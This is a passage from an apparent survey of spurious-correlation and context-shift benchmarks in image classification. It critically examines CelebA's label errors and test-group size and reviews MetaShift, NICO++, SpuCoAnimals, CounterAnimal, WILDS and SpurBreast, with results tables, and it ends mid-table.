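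Attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, suggest that networks use the face. The maps that Garg and colleagues show highlight the eyes, cheeks and mouth for the easy "blond" branch, and the hair for the hard branch. They show maps for only five randomly chosen images per branch.

In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured this more systematically. They scored how much the map for each attribute overlaps with the map for "Male", where 1 means the two are identical. Blond hair and wavy hair are about equally correlated with gender, but blond hair scored higher (0.72 against 0.65). They then retrained the networks on subsets of images in which the correlation with "Male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. As the correlation weakened, the overlap shrank for wavy hair but did not change for blond hair.

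Serianni and colleagues suspect that some unlabelled property connects blond hair with gender, and suggest that rebalancing methods might therefore work poorly. The large gains from equal sampling and group DRO are hard to reconcile with this suggestion. As Serianni and colleagues acknowledge, an attention map shows which parts of an image a network attends to, but not what information it uses from them. A network might attend to the eyebrows, for instance, because their colour is a fair clue to hair colour.

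Hair length may also explain part of the failure on blond men. Serianni and colleagues cite earlier work that found hidden biases in CelebA involving hair length and the area of visible hair. If blond men mostly have short hair, their photographs contain less evidence of its colour, although the threshold for calling a man blond is already higher than for a woman. Part of the failure would then come from how much hair is visible, which reweighting cannot change.

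### Errors in the labels

CelebA's makers say the labels came from "a professional labeling company" but do not describe the procedure. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* adds only that the annotators were paid adults. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) checks the labels in three ways.

First, two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random images, looking only at the cropped faces. Second, the team found 5,068 pairs of images showing the same photograph of a face, perhaps edited differently, and counted how often CelebA's own labels contradicted each other. Third, for the 12 labels on which the annotators agreed at least 95 per cent of the time, the team estimated error rates from at least 500 images with each value of the label. The table shows some of the results.

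| Label | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicates contradicted (of 5,068 pairs) | Errors among "yes" labels (%) | Errors among "no" labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | | |
| Brown hair | 284 | 376 | | |
| Black hair | 232 | 270 | | |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | | |
| Grey hair | 37 | 49 | 17.0 | 3.8 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 57.4 | 1.0 |
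| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Blond hair missed the 95 per cent cut-off, so Wu and colleagues give no error rate for it. The 112 contradictions look few because most of the pairs show people with other hair colours. The counts imply that 859 pairs have at least one "blond" label, and in 13 per cent of those the other image is labelled "not blond".

Much of this disagreement probably arises because hair colour is a matter of degree. Dark blond shades into light brown, and lighting or dye can move a person across the boundary. Sagawa and colleagues call the other class "dark", but it contains everyone without the "blond" label, which can include people who are grey or bald or whose hat hides their hair.

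Annotators may also judge whether hair is blond by different standards for men and women. Park and He found a similar difference for the label "Attractive". Women receive it more often than men, but signs of ageing and masculine features reduce their chances of receiving it more than they reduce men's. If annotators were likewise quicker to call a woman's light brown hair blond, gender would help predict the label, and a network that used gender would be reproducing the annotators' habit. The hair figures from Wu and colleagues don't separate men from women, so they can't show whether this happens.

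### Whether the errors reach the blond men

Labelling errors in a large group can distort a small one. If annotators wrongly labelled 1 per cent of the roughly 67,000 non-blond men as "blond", those images, about 670 in total, would make up half of the "blond men" group.

Errors in the gender label could have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues judged 4.2 per cent of the "Male" labels to be wrong. At that rate, the training set contains about 2,870 women labelled as men. If 24 per cent of them are blond, like women in the dataset generally, about 690 of the 1,387 "blond men" are women.

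The true number is probably much lower. If errors were random at that rate, nearly 190 of the duplicate pairs would have contradictory gender labels, but only 12 do. The original annotators may have made the same mistake on both copies, or the auditors may have misjudged some faces because they saw only the crops. The 4.2 per cent estimate is also based on just 21 errors in a sample of 500. These figures don't establish how many of the faces labelled as blond men are labelled correctly.

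*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) examined the errors of a model with 89 per cent worst-group accuracy and found people with blond hair among the images labelled non-blond. If 20 of the 180 "blond men" in the test set were wrongly labelled, a perfect classifier would score only 88.9 per cent on that group, which is also group DRO's best score in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. Scores near 89 per cent may therefore be close to the maximum the labels allow, but nobody can tell without relabelling those 180 images.

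Two broader audits provide less information about hair. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels, and concludes that the dataset may be unsuitable for evaluating methods for imbalanced classes. Because each image has 40 labels, an average error rate of about 1 per cent per label would produce that figure if errors were independent. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) checked a few labels, not including hair colour, in a random sample of 100 images and found errors in 15 of them.

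Wu and colleagues also produced corrected labels for one attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open. Networks trained and tested on the original labels were about 94 per cent accurate. The same networks scored only 85 to 86 per cent on the corrected test labels, while networks trained on corrected labels scored over 95 per cent. Correcting only the test labels for blond hair could likewise make every method look worse. Annotators would first have to agree on what counts as "blond".

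### Repeated people and the size of the test group

CelebA has 10,177 identities, so each person appears in about 20 photographs on average. The official split puts each identity in only one of the three sets, which should prevent a network from being tested on people it has already seen. The duplicates that Wu and colleagues found were all within single identities, so they do not cross between sets.

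The identity labels also have errors. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found different people merged under one name, such as Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones, and others split between several labels because their names were spelled differently. Almost all the split names were non-Western. A person with two labels could be in both the training and the test set. Wu and colleagues describe a cleaned version of the dataset that dropped about 5,100 images and 181 identities, so this leakage is probably limited.

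Having several photographs of the same man matters more for the precision of the scores. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 2.3 points for group DRO's 88.9 per cent, calculated as if the 180 photographs were independent. The photographs almost certainly show far fewer than 180 men, and a network that misjudges one photograph of a man is likely to misjudge other photographs of him. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, and a lead of two or three points on this benchmark is weak evidence that one method is better.

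Scores also vary with training settings. Published worst-group scores for ERM include 40.3, 41.1, 45 and 47.8 per cent. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* varied the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters and found two combinations that raised ERM above 60 per cent. With full group labels, group DRO's reported scores range from 80 per cent in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* to 89.3 per cent in Garg and colleagues' results.

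### Stronger correlations and other face sets

Some researchers strengthen CelebA's correlation by discarding images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) keeps blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, but samples each group to a chosen size. The images are still real, but the experimenter sets the strength of the correlation, as with the coloured digits.

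The effect is easiest to see with an invented selection of 10,000 images, made up of 4,900 blond women, 4,900 non-blond men and 100 people in each of the other two groups. Guessing hair colour from gender alone is right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in the original data. The $r$ needed to call a man blond barely changes, from 48.2 to 49. The big change is that non-blond women become a true minority. Strengthening the correlation makes CelebA a test much like Waterbirds, but no real collection of celebrity photographs has such a strong pairing.

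Other face sets, including biased FFHQ and selections from UTKFace, build in a correlation between age and gender. Age, like hair colour, is a matter of degree, and as in CelebA, the two correlated attributes show in the same parts of the face. An experimenter can replace the background behind a bird without altering the bird, but can't change a person's apparent gender without altering the features that show age. The photographs of actors in *Learning Not to Learn* posed the same problem.

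### Unintended cues in tests of gender bias

Gender is the unwanted cue in the CelebA task. In benchmarks that are meant to measure how models treat men and women, the unwanted cues are all the other differences between the photographs of men and those of women. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* examined four such collections of real photographs: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE.

The researchers first trained classifiers to predict the annotated gender from reduced versions of each image, using equal numbers of men and women so that guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the image were 71 to 81 per cent accurate. Those given the background, with the person blacked out, reached 58 to 66 per cent, and those given a colour version shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels reached 56 to 68 per cent. Accuracy from lighting alone was close to chance in three of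 the four collections.

They then changed one cue at a time and measured the bias score again. For models that answer questions about an image, such as "Is this person selfish?", the score is the difference between men and women in the share of "yes" answers. Masking 10 per cent of the objects changed this score by an average of 20.1 per cent for one model, LLaVA-OneVision. The largest change was 175 per cent among models of this type and 43 per cent among variants of CLIP, which match images with text. People could still recognise gender in the altered images.

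These percentages are relative to the original score, so a small score can make them large. A gap that widens from 1 to 2.75 percentage points has changed by 175 per cent. The researchers excluded gaps below half a point, but small gaps above that threshold can still produce large percentages. The comparison between cues is more convincing. Large changes to brightness, which is only weakly correlated with gender, had little effect, while small changes to objects and backgrounds had large effects. The researchers doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such cues, and recommend publishing each bias score together with its sensitivity to these changes.

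CelebA's photographs show mostly faces, so objects and backgrounds probably matter less. The photographs still vary in make-up, hair length and clothing, and balancing the numbers of men and women does not balance these.

### Whether to keep using CelebA

Bell and colleagues hold the "firm view that CelebA should not be used for benchmarking" on ethical grounds, although it passed all their tests of validity and had the highest score for difficulty caused by a spurious correlation. The task treats gender as a binary attribute assigned by an outside annotator, and they argue that this reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

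Researchers who still use the dataset often accept part of this criticism. Serianni and colleagues write that the "Male" label forces people's presentation into a binary and is not clearly defined, but they follow existing practice to test their metric. Park and He describe the two categories as perceived sex, since annotators judged them from appearance. They study the labels as judgments rather than as facts about the people shown, so the ethical objection hardly applies to their use.

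CelebA's practical advantages are its size, its real photographs and the years of earlier results available for comparison. Its 1,387 blond men also give a network far more examples to learn from than the 56 waterbirds on land. Later additions, including outlines of hair, nose and other parts of the face for 30,000 images, have made it more useful. It can also be used to study classifiers that work worse for some people because of their gender, a real concern that datasets of birds and digits cannot represent.

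That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark measures whether a network finds blond hair on men, according to labels of uncertain quality, rather than whether a classifier treats men and women fairly in any task that matters to them. The small test group and the noisy labels are reasons to rank general methods on another dataset, even for someone who is not persuaded by the ethical objection. CelebA seems easier to defend as an object of study, or as a way to check a new result against older ones.

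## Context shifts found in real photographs

Sagawa and colleagues created the CelebA task by pairing two labels already in the dataset. The same approach works for any dataset that records something about each photograph besides its class, such as the other objects in it, the search phrase used to find it or the camera that took it. Researchers group the photographs by this information and choose which to use for training and which for testing.

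### Context shift and spurious correlation

The context of a photograph is what surrounds the object, or the conditions under which someone took the picture. A context shift is a difference in context between the training data and the test data. Suppose a network trains on photographs of 100 cats and 100 dogs, all in kitchens, and the test photographs show both animals in gardens. The context has shifted, but the network cannot have learned to use the kitchen as a shortcut, because both animals always appeared in one.

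Suppose the training photographs show cats in kitchens and dogs in gardens, and the test photographs show dogs in kitchens. Both settings appeared in training, but a network that has learned to label kitchen scenes as cats gets every test image wrong. Let $y$ be the label and $c$ the context. A context shift means that $P_{\text{train}}(c) \neq P_{\text{test}}(c)$. A spurious correlation requires that $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y)$, so context helps predict the label in training. Either can occur without the other, and both can lower accuracy.

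### MetaShift

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts the photographs in Visual Genome, where annotators recorded the objects in each scene and their attributes. In the version used, these records, called scene graphs, cover 113,018 photographs and 1,702 kinds of object.

The procedure handles one class at a time. For "cat", it takes every photograph with a cat and makes one subset for every other tag in those photographs, such as "cat with sink" or "cat with fence". It discards very small subsets, for example those with under 25 images. This produces 12,868 subsets across 410 classes, with an average of about 200 images per subset.

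A photograph of a cat with a sink and a tap belongs to two subsets. Liang and Zou measure how much two subsets $X$ and $Y$ coincide with

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

If 40 photographs show a cat with a sink, 30 show a cat with a tap and 24 show both, the overlap is 24/30, or 0.8.

The subsets of a class form a graph, with links weighted by overlap. Each subset $i$ then gets coordinates $z_i$ that minimise

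$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|z_i - z_j\|^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the overlap between subsets $i$ and $j$. Placing two subsets with a large overlap far apart is costly, and constraints on the coordinates stop all the subsets from landing on one point. The distance between two subsets is the straight-line distance between their coordinates. It can be short even if they share no photographs, because both may overlap with a third subset. The distance depends only on tags, and the pixels play no part in it.

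In the cat-and-dog task, all the training cats appear with a sofa or a bed, and the test set is 129 photographs of dogs with a shelf. The training set always has 400 images, and only the contexts of the dogs in it change. The last column gives the best result from four other methods: IRM, group DRO, CORAL and CDANN. CDANN trains features that do not reveal the environment.

| Training dogs appear with | Distance to test dogs | ERM accuracy (%) | Best other method (%) |
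|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet or bed | 0.44 | 84.4 | 83.7 |
| Bag or box | 0.71 | 60.5 | about 62 |
| Bench or bike | 1.12 | 35.7 | 48.1 |
| Boat or surfboard | 1.43 | 24.0 | 34.1 |

The test set contains only dogs, so a network that always predicted "dog" would score 100 per cent. At the greatest distance, the ERM network classified 98 of the 129 dogs as cats.

The task adds a spurious correlation as the distance grows, so the fall in accuracy reflects both changes. Unfamiliar surroundings alone do not easily explain such a one-sided result. Training dogs with cabinets and beds are usually indoors, like the training cats, so an indoor scene hardly helps to tell them apart. When the training dogs are instead shown with boats and surfboards, they are usually outdoors. An indoor scene then becomes evidence for "cat", even though the test dogs are indoors too, beside shelves.

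The fall in accuracy is far too large to be chance, but chance could explain many of the differences between methods. With 129 photographs, an accuracy of 60.5 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points. At the greatest distance, Group DRO scores 26.4 per cent and ERM scores 24.0, a difference of three photographs.

Distances are not comparable between tasks either. In a task with elephants and horses, where the distance was 1.44, ERM recognised 72.9 per cent of the horses near barns. This was three times its score for dogs in another task, where the distance was 1.43. Liang and Zou calculate the coordinates separately for each class, and co-occurring tags do not measure how easily a network can learn the animal or its surroundings.

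The later version in *Discover and Cure* (2023) keeps the dogs with benches and bikes for training but tests on 201 cats and 259 dogs with shelves, so a network can no longer do well by always answering "dog". The smallest training group is 145 dogs with benches. In training, each context still appears with only one class.

Liang and Zou also built a version in which most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors, so outdoor cats and indoor dogs are minority groups. It has 1,700 training images and a balanced test set of 576.

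| Minority share of training images (%) | ERM, average (%) | ERM, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| 6 | 82.3 | 70.1 |
| 1 | 75.9 | 56.2 |

At 1 per cent, the two minority groups together have only 17 images. CDANN had the best worst-group accuracy at that level, 62.5 per cent, and classified nine more photographs correctly than ERM in a test group of 144. The ERM scores may also be slightly inflated, because Liang and Zou used the DomainBed version of ERM, which they note oversamples small domains.

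### What the tags leave out

A tag means only that an object is somewhere in the photograph. "Dog with bike" covers both a dog in a bicycle basket and a dog asleep across the room from a bicycle. The context can also be a rough guess based on such tags. Liang and Zou repeated the indoor and outdoor task with COCO, another annotated collection. They defined "indoor" by objects such as furniture and appliances and "outdoor" by vehicles and sports equipment, so a dog with a frisbee in a living room could count as outdoors.

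Scene graphs are also incomplete, because annotators do not tag everything in a picture. Liang and Zou argue that this makes the tasks more realistic, since a real collection of dog photographs is more likely to be 80 per cent indoors than 100 per cent. This seems right for a training set, where missing tags mostly add exceptions to the pairing of class and context, but it is less convincing for a test set, where a wrongly sorted photograph counts towards the wrong group's accuracy.

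Missing tags can change the distances too. If annotators had missed half the sinks in the example above, 20 photographs would have the sink tag and 12 of those would also have the tap tag, so the overlap would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 even though the pictures were the same. Liang and Zou also warn that MetaShift may inherit Visual Genome's biases, such as annotators' tendency to label people as male when their gender is unclear.

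The larger problem is that photographs with different tags differ in many ways at once. A dog on a surfboard differs from a dog beside a cabinet in background, lighting, pose, distance from the camera and perhaps wet fur. The subset's name identifies only one of these differences, which may not be the one that caused the error.

A new context is not always difficult. In another experiment, Liang and Zou left photographs of cats with taps and dogs with frisbees out of training, and the network still recognised 98.1 per cent of those cats and 96.6 per cent of those dogs. They suggest that these subsets are easy. The contexts might also have helped, since a frisbee is a good clue that the animal is a dog.

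### NICO and NICO++

NICO's contexts were chosen before its photographs were collected. Search-engine queries that combined an object with a setting produced 190 sets of images in 19 classes. Its successor, *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022), expanded this to 80 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and other objects. All classes share ten contexts, including grass, water, winter and dim light, and each class has ten more of its own. Most of the shared contexts have at least 200 images per class, and most of the others have at least 50.

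The search phrase, such as "dog sitting on grass", supplies the context label. Two annotators checked each image, and it stayed in the dataset only if both agreed. About 232,400 of more than a million downloaded images remained.

Every class in NICO++ appears in the common contexts, so the dataset can produce a context shift with little or no spurious correlation. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on all 80 classes in six common contexts and tested them on the same classes in the other four. Grass in a training photograph is then of little use for predicting the class, apart from the effect of unequal numbers of images. The table's first two rows use different sets of six training contexts. The oracle is a network trained on other images from the test contexts.

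| Setting | ERM (%) | Best method (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common contexts, first split | 77.5 | 79.5 | 85.6 |
| Common contexts, second split | 79.2 | 80.8 | 86.3 |
| Random contexts for each class | 74.2 | 77.4 | 84.6 |
| Compositional | 78.0 | 79.6 | 86.2 |

ERM scored 7 to 8 points below the oracle in the first two rows, even though context barely predicted the label in training. A loss of accuracy in new surroundings therefore does not alone show that a network relied on a shortcut. Group DRO did no better than ERM here, with 77.6 and 79.2 per cent, and IRM did about nine points worse.

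The last two rows give each class a different mix of contexts. In training, every class has two dominant contexts, with all their images included, and 12 minor contexts with 50 images each. In the random setting, a context that dominates one class in training can appear with another class at test, which can mislead a network that learned the original pairing. In the compositional setting, the dominant contexts never appear in the test set, so Zhang and colleagues say that this setting has no spurious correlation between the dominant contexts and the labels. A network may still learn such a pairing in training, but no test image pairs a dominant context with a different class.

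The gap between ERM and the oracle is 10.4 points in the random setting and 8.2 in the compositional one. Misleading pairings may account for the extra two points, but the comparison is rough because the settings also differ in their test contexts. On these figures, most of the loss comes from the new contexts.

Zhang and colleagues also try to measure how much the rule connecting images to labels changes between contexts. They train one network on each side of the split and compare the errors each makes on the other side's images. The estimates are 0.15 to 0.19 for NICO++ and 0.43 to 0.54 for PACS. Since a person would call a dog a dog in either context, a value above zero may reflect learned patterns that don't transfer, including shortcuts, rather than a change in what the labels mean.

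Collecting photographs through a search engine introduces bias, because the engine finds pictures that people have posted and that match the phrase. This probably favours clear, typical examples and, for odd pairings, staged ones. Requiring a minimum number of images per context also removes any information about how often the pairing occurs in life. NICO++ has real photographs, but the experimenter still decides how strongly context and class are correlated. Its class-specific contexts also mix several kinds of change, including actions, colours and camera angles. A change of action can alter the core feature, since a running dog has a different shape from a sitting one.

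*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds a smaller benchmark from MetaCoCo, a collection of this type. The benchmark has 26 kinds of animal, each with eight types of background, and tests how well a method flags images that belong to none of the training classes but have familiar-looking backgrounds.

### SpuCoAnimals

In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) used whole photographs to build a dataset with a strong correlation like that of Waterbirds. They grouped ImageNet's fine-grained categories into four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dog breeds and big dog breeds. Landbirds correlate with land backgrounds, waterbirds with water, small dogs with indoor scenes and big dogs with outdoor ones.

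ImageNet has no background labels, so Joshi and colleagues labeled the backgrounds using CLIP, an image-and-text model. They gave it captions such as "lake background" and "forest background" and assigned each photograph to the best match. For each class, they selected 10,000 images with the usual background and 500 with the other. The test set has 500 images per group. The table shows the accuracy of an ERM network trained from random starting weights.

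| Group | Training images | ERM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 10,000 | 78.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 500 | 33.2 |
| Waterbirds on water | 10,000 | 86.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 500 | 12.5 |
| Small dogs indoors | 10,000 | 89.9 |
| Small dogs outdoors | 500 | 8.3 |
| Big dogs outdoors | 10,000 | 78.9 |
| Big dogs indoors | 500 | 10.2 |

The unweighted average of the eight figures is about 50 per cent, and weighting them by training frequency gives 80.3 per cent. Three of the minority groups score well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four classes, so the background must often lead the network to predict the wrong class.

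The correlation only partly explains the low scores. Training on batches with equal numbers from each group raised worst-group accuracy to 41.1 per cent but lowered the weighted average to 49.9, so these networks also misclassified many ordinary images. Without pretraining, 500 examples may be too few to learn what distinguishes a small breed from a big one. The method in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reached a similar worst-group accuracy of 42.0 per cent with balanced groups, and 9.7 per cent without them.

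CLIP's background labels may also be wrong, because CLIP may have learned the same associations as the networks under test. If a duck makes CLIP more likely to choose "lake background", some ducks on grass will end up in the majority group. Joshi and colleagues set confidence thresholds, which should remove the least certain cases but cannot remove those in which CLIP is confidently wrong.

### CounterAnimal

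In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) wanted a test designed for CLIP. Most earlier benchmarks targeted weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet, but CLIP models learn from huge collections of web images that may contain different correlations.

To build CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs per species from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labelled each background from a list of 14, including water, snow, grass and sky. A CLIP model then classified every photograph by choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept a species if the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the species' "easy" group, and those with the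 lowest-accuracy background became its "hard" group. The dataset has 45 species, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

The model used for selection recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 per cent on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8 per cent in the sky to 41.8 per cent in trees. The next table gives averages over all 45 species. Its last column, calculated from the two accuracies, is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

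| Model and training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION400M (selected the groups) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
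| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 | 1.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models and better-filtered training data reduce the problem, while more data alone does not. The accuracy drops are consistent with this, but every model in the table makes nearly twice as many errors on the hard photographs, so the better models may just make fewer errors everywhere. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold under a measure that adjusts for overall accuracy.

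They also tested two chatbots that can process images, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA, whose accuracy dropped less (8.3 and 10.0 points) but was below 50 per cent even on easy photographs. To save computation, they gave each chatbot only 20 class names to choose from. The CLIP scores printed beside these results are identical to its 1,000-name scores, so CLIP may not have been limited to the same 20 names.

Wang and colleagues' most surprising finding is that networks trained on ImageNet had smaller accuracy drops than CLIP models of the same design. They selected backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed, so other CLIP models would probably fail there more than ImageNet networks do. This may explain part of the difference, and they acknowledge that the dataset targets CLIP. Still, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 15 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the effect on such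 networks as limited.

Selecting by one model's errors also inflates that model's drop. Two groups of average size with the same true accuracy of 50 per cent would differ by more than five points about four times in ten by chance. The procedure compares several backgrounds and keeps the extremes, which makes large chance differences more likely. An average drop of 30 points is far too large to be due to chance, and other models show drops too. But those models were tested on the same photographs, so if the hard group happened to contain blurrier or more distant animals, it would be hard for all of them.

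"Hard" does not mean "unusual" either. For sea lions, the easy background is sand and the hard one is water, and scorpions are easy indoors and hard outdoors. Later users often treat the two words as equivalent. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, describes the two halves as typical habitats and uncommon backgrounds, and uses the first for training and the second for testing.

For many species, the background is also a weak clue to the label. Grass is the easy background for 15 of the 45 species, including lions, cheetahs, hyenas and African hunting dogs, so it cannot help a model tell these animals apart. It is the hard background for 11 others, which supports the view that difficulty depends on the pairing of animal and background, not on grass itself.

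The animal can change along with its background, though. A vulture has its wings spread in the sky but usually not in a tree. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans have snow as their easy background and grass as their hard one, but both are white in winter and brownish in summer. A model that missed a brown Arctic fox on grass might be relying on coat colour rather than the background.

Two studies from 2025 support this concern. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated the object from its background before classifying it. The gap between the halves of CounterAnimal barely changed for two strong CLIP models, staying at about 10 points for one and 6 for the other, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked groups of pixels to find which parts of an image affected CLIP's prediction. It attributes the errors to viewpoint, scale and confusion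 between similar species, and proposes a replacement, COVAR, that varies these factors systematically.

### Cameras, hospitals and regions

With metadata recorded during collection, researchers don't have to guess a context from the picture. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with such metadata, six of which consist of images. They call each metadata value, such as one camera or one hospital, a domain.

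| Dataset | Task | Domain | Domains | Images | Images per domain (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species | Camera | 323 | 203,029 | 630 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in tissue | Hospital | 5 | 455,954 | 91,000 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic change in cells | Experimental batch | 51 | 125,510 | 2,500 |
| GlobalWheat | Finding heads of wheat | Place and time | 47 | 6,515 | 140 |
| FMoW | Land use from satellites | Year and region | 80 | 523,846 | 6,500 |
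| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellites | Country, urban or rural | 46 | 19,669 | 430 |

Koh and colleagues describe the training data as a mixture of domains, $P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d P_d$, where $q_d$ is the share of domain $d$. The test data has different shares, or domains absent from training. The definition does not require the domain to predict the label, but it may do so in practice, since a camera beside a river probably records a different mix of species from one in dry woodland. A drop in accuracy at a new camera could therefore come from a shortcut, from unfamiliar scenery or from both.

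In the satellite task, a standard network was 55.3 per cent accurate on land use in the Americas and 32.8 per cent in Africa. Schools and houses look different from region to region, so the core feature itself varies, and a network that ignored the surroundings might still do worse in one region.

WILDS has the best claim to realism of the datasets in this section, because its makers worked with specialists to choose splits that match how people would use the models. But they included only shifts that substantially reduced accuracy, and left out several candidates that did not, including photographs taken in different places for self-driving cars. WILDS therefore shows that some natural shifts greatly reduce accuracy, but not how common such shifts are.

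### SpurBreast and selected medical scans

Medical records include many details about the patient and the scanner, so researchers can look for a shortcut instead of assuming one. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) uses magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients from Duke University. Each scan has about 250 slices, and the task is to identify which ones contain a tumour.

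Won and colleagues examined over 100 recorded features. For each one they tested, they took all the tumour slices from patients with one value of the feature and all the healthy slices from patients with another. The feature therefore correlates perfectly with the label in training and validation, leaving the minority groups empty. The test set contains both tumour and healthy slices from each of 150 randomly chosen patients. The table shows ResNet-50 results.

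| Feature paired with the label | Training patients | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (400 patients) | 400 | 75 | 77 |
| Ethnicity | 200 | 85 | 72 |
| Menopause status | 400 | 85 | 71 |
| Type of surgery | 400 | 70 | 74 |
| Magnetic field strength | 400 | 99 | 52 |
| Vertical alignment | 500 | 100 | 52 |

The scanners have a field strength of 1.5 or 3 tesla. People cannot tell the resulting images apart, but the network labelled the 1.5-tesla slices as tumours and the 3-tesla slices as healthy. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same pattern, with validation accuracy near 100 per cent and test accuracy near 50 per cent. Ethnicity and menopause status were just as strongly correlated with the label but harmed performance much less, presumably because they are harder to detect in a slice.

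The scans and their field strengths are real, but Won and colleagues created the correlation between field strength and tumours by taking tumour slices and healthy slices from different patients. In the original data, both kinds of slice from a patient come from the same scanner, so field strength cannot separate them. A hospital could create a similar pattern by scanning suspected cases on one machine and routine cases on another, but the Duke scans are not evidence that this happens.

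Vertical alignment is a less natural cue. It records whether data augmentation flipped an image upside down, so it is a synthetic shortcut in real scans. Judging by the detailed scores, the network missed about 96 per cent of the tumours in the test set and classified every healthy slice correctly. This would be expected if nearly all the test slices had the orientation paired with healthy slices in training. A test with both orientations for each class would have produced both missed tumours and false positives.

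*Discover and Cure* applies similar selection to photographs of skin lesions. Its training splits strengthen the correlation between melanoma and marks such as rulers, ink and gel bubbles, and its test splits reverse it. Such marks do appear in doctors' photographs, so the cue is natural even though the researchers chose its strength.

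## Kinds of subpopulation shift and the suites that test them

Networks do badly on some groups in both NICO++ and Waterbirds, but for different reasons. NICO++ tests a network in contexts it never trained on, while Waterbirds tests it on familiar backgrounds paired with birds that rarely appeared on them in training. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of subpopulation shift. Under a spurious correlation, an attribute such as background predicts the label in training but not at test. Under attribute imbalance, some values of the attribute are rare in training, and under class imbalance, some labels are rare. Under attribute generalisation, some attribute values are absent from training.

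The table shows an invented training set of 1,000 images for each kind, along with a balanced set for comparison.

| Training set | Cow, grass | Cow, sand | Camel, grass | Camel, sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Spurious correlation | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| Attribute imbalance | 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| Class imbalance | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| Absent attribute value | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

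### Core, attribute and class terms

Yang and colleagues treat an image $x$ as a combination of its core feature $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a label $y$ as $P(x \mid y)P(y)/P(x)$. Writing $x$ as the pair $(x_{\text{core}}, a)$ and splitting the numerator and denominator with the chain rule gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}$$

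With two classes, dividing the expression for "camel" by the one for "cow" cancels the denominators and gives the odds of "camel" as the product of three ratios.

Suppose a hazy photograph shows a camel on grass, the camel's outline is three times as common among camels as among cows, and outline and background are unrelated within each class. An ideal classifier with the exact training probabilities would give the following answers.

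| Training set | Core ratio | Attribute ratio | Class ratio | Probability of "camel" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
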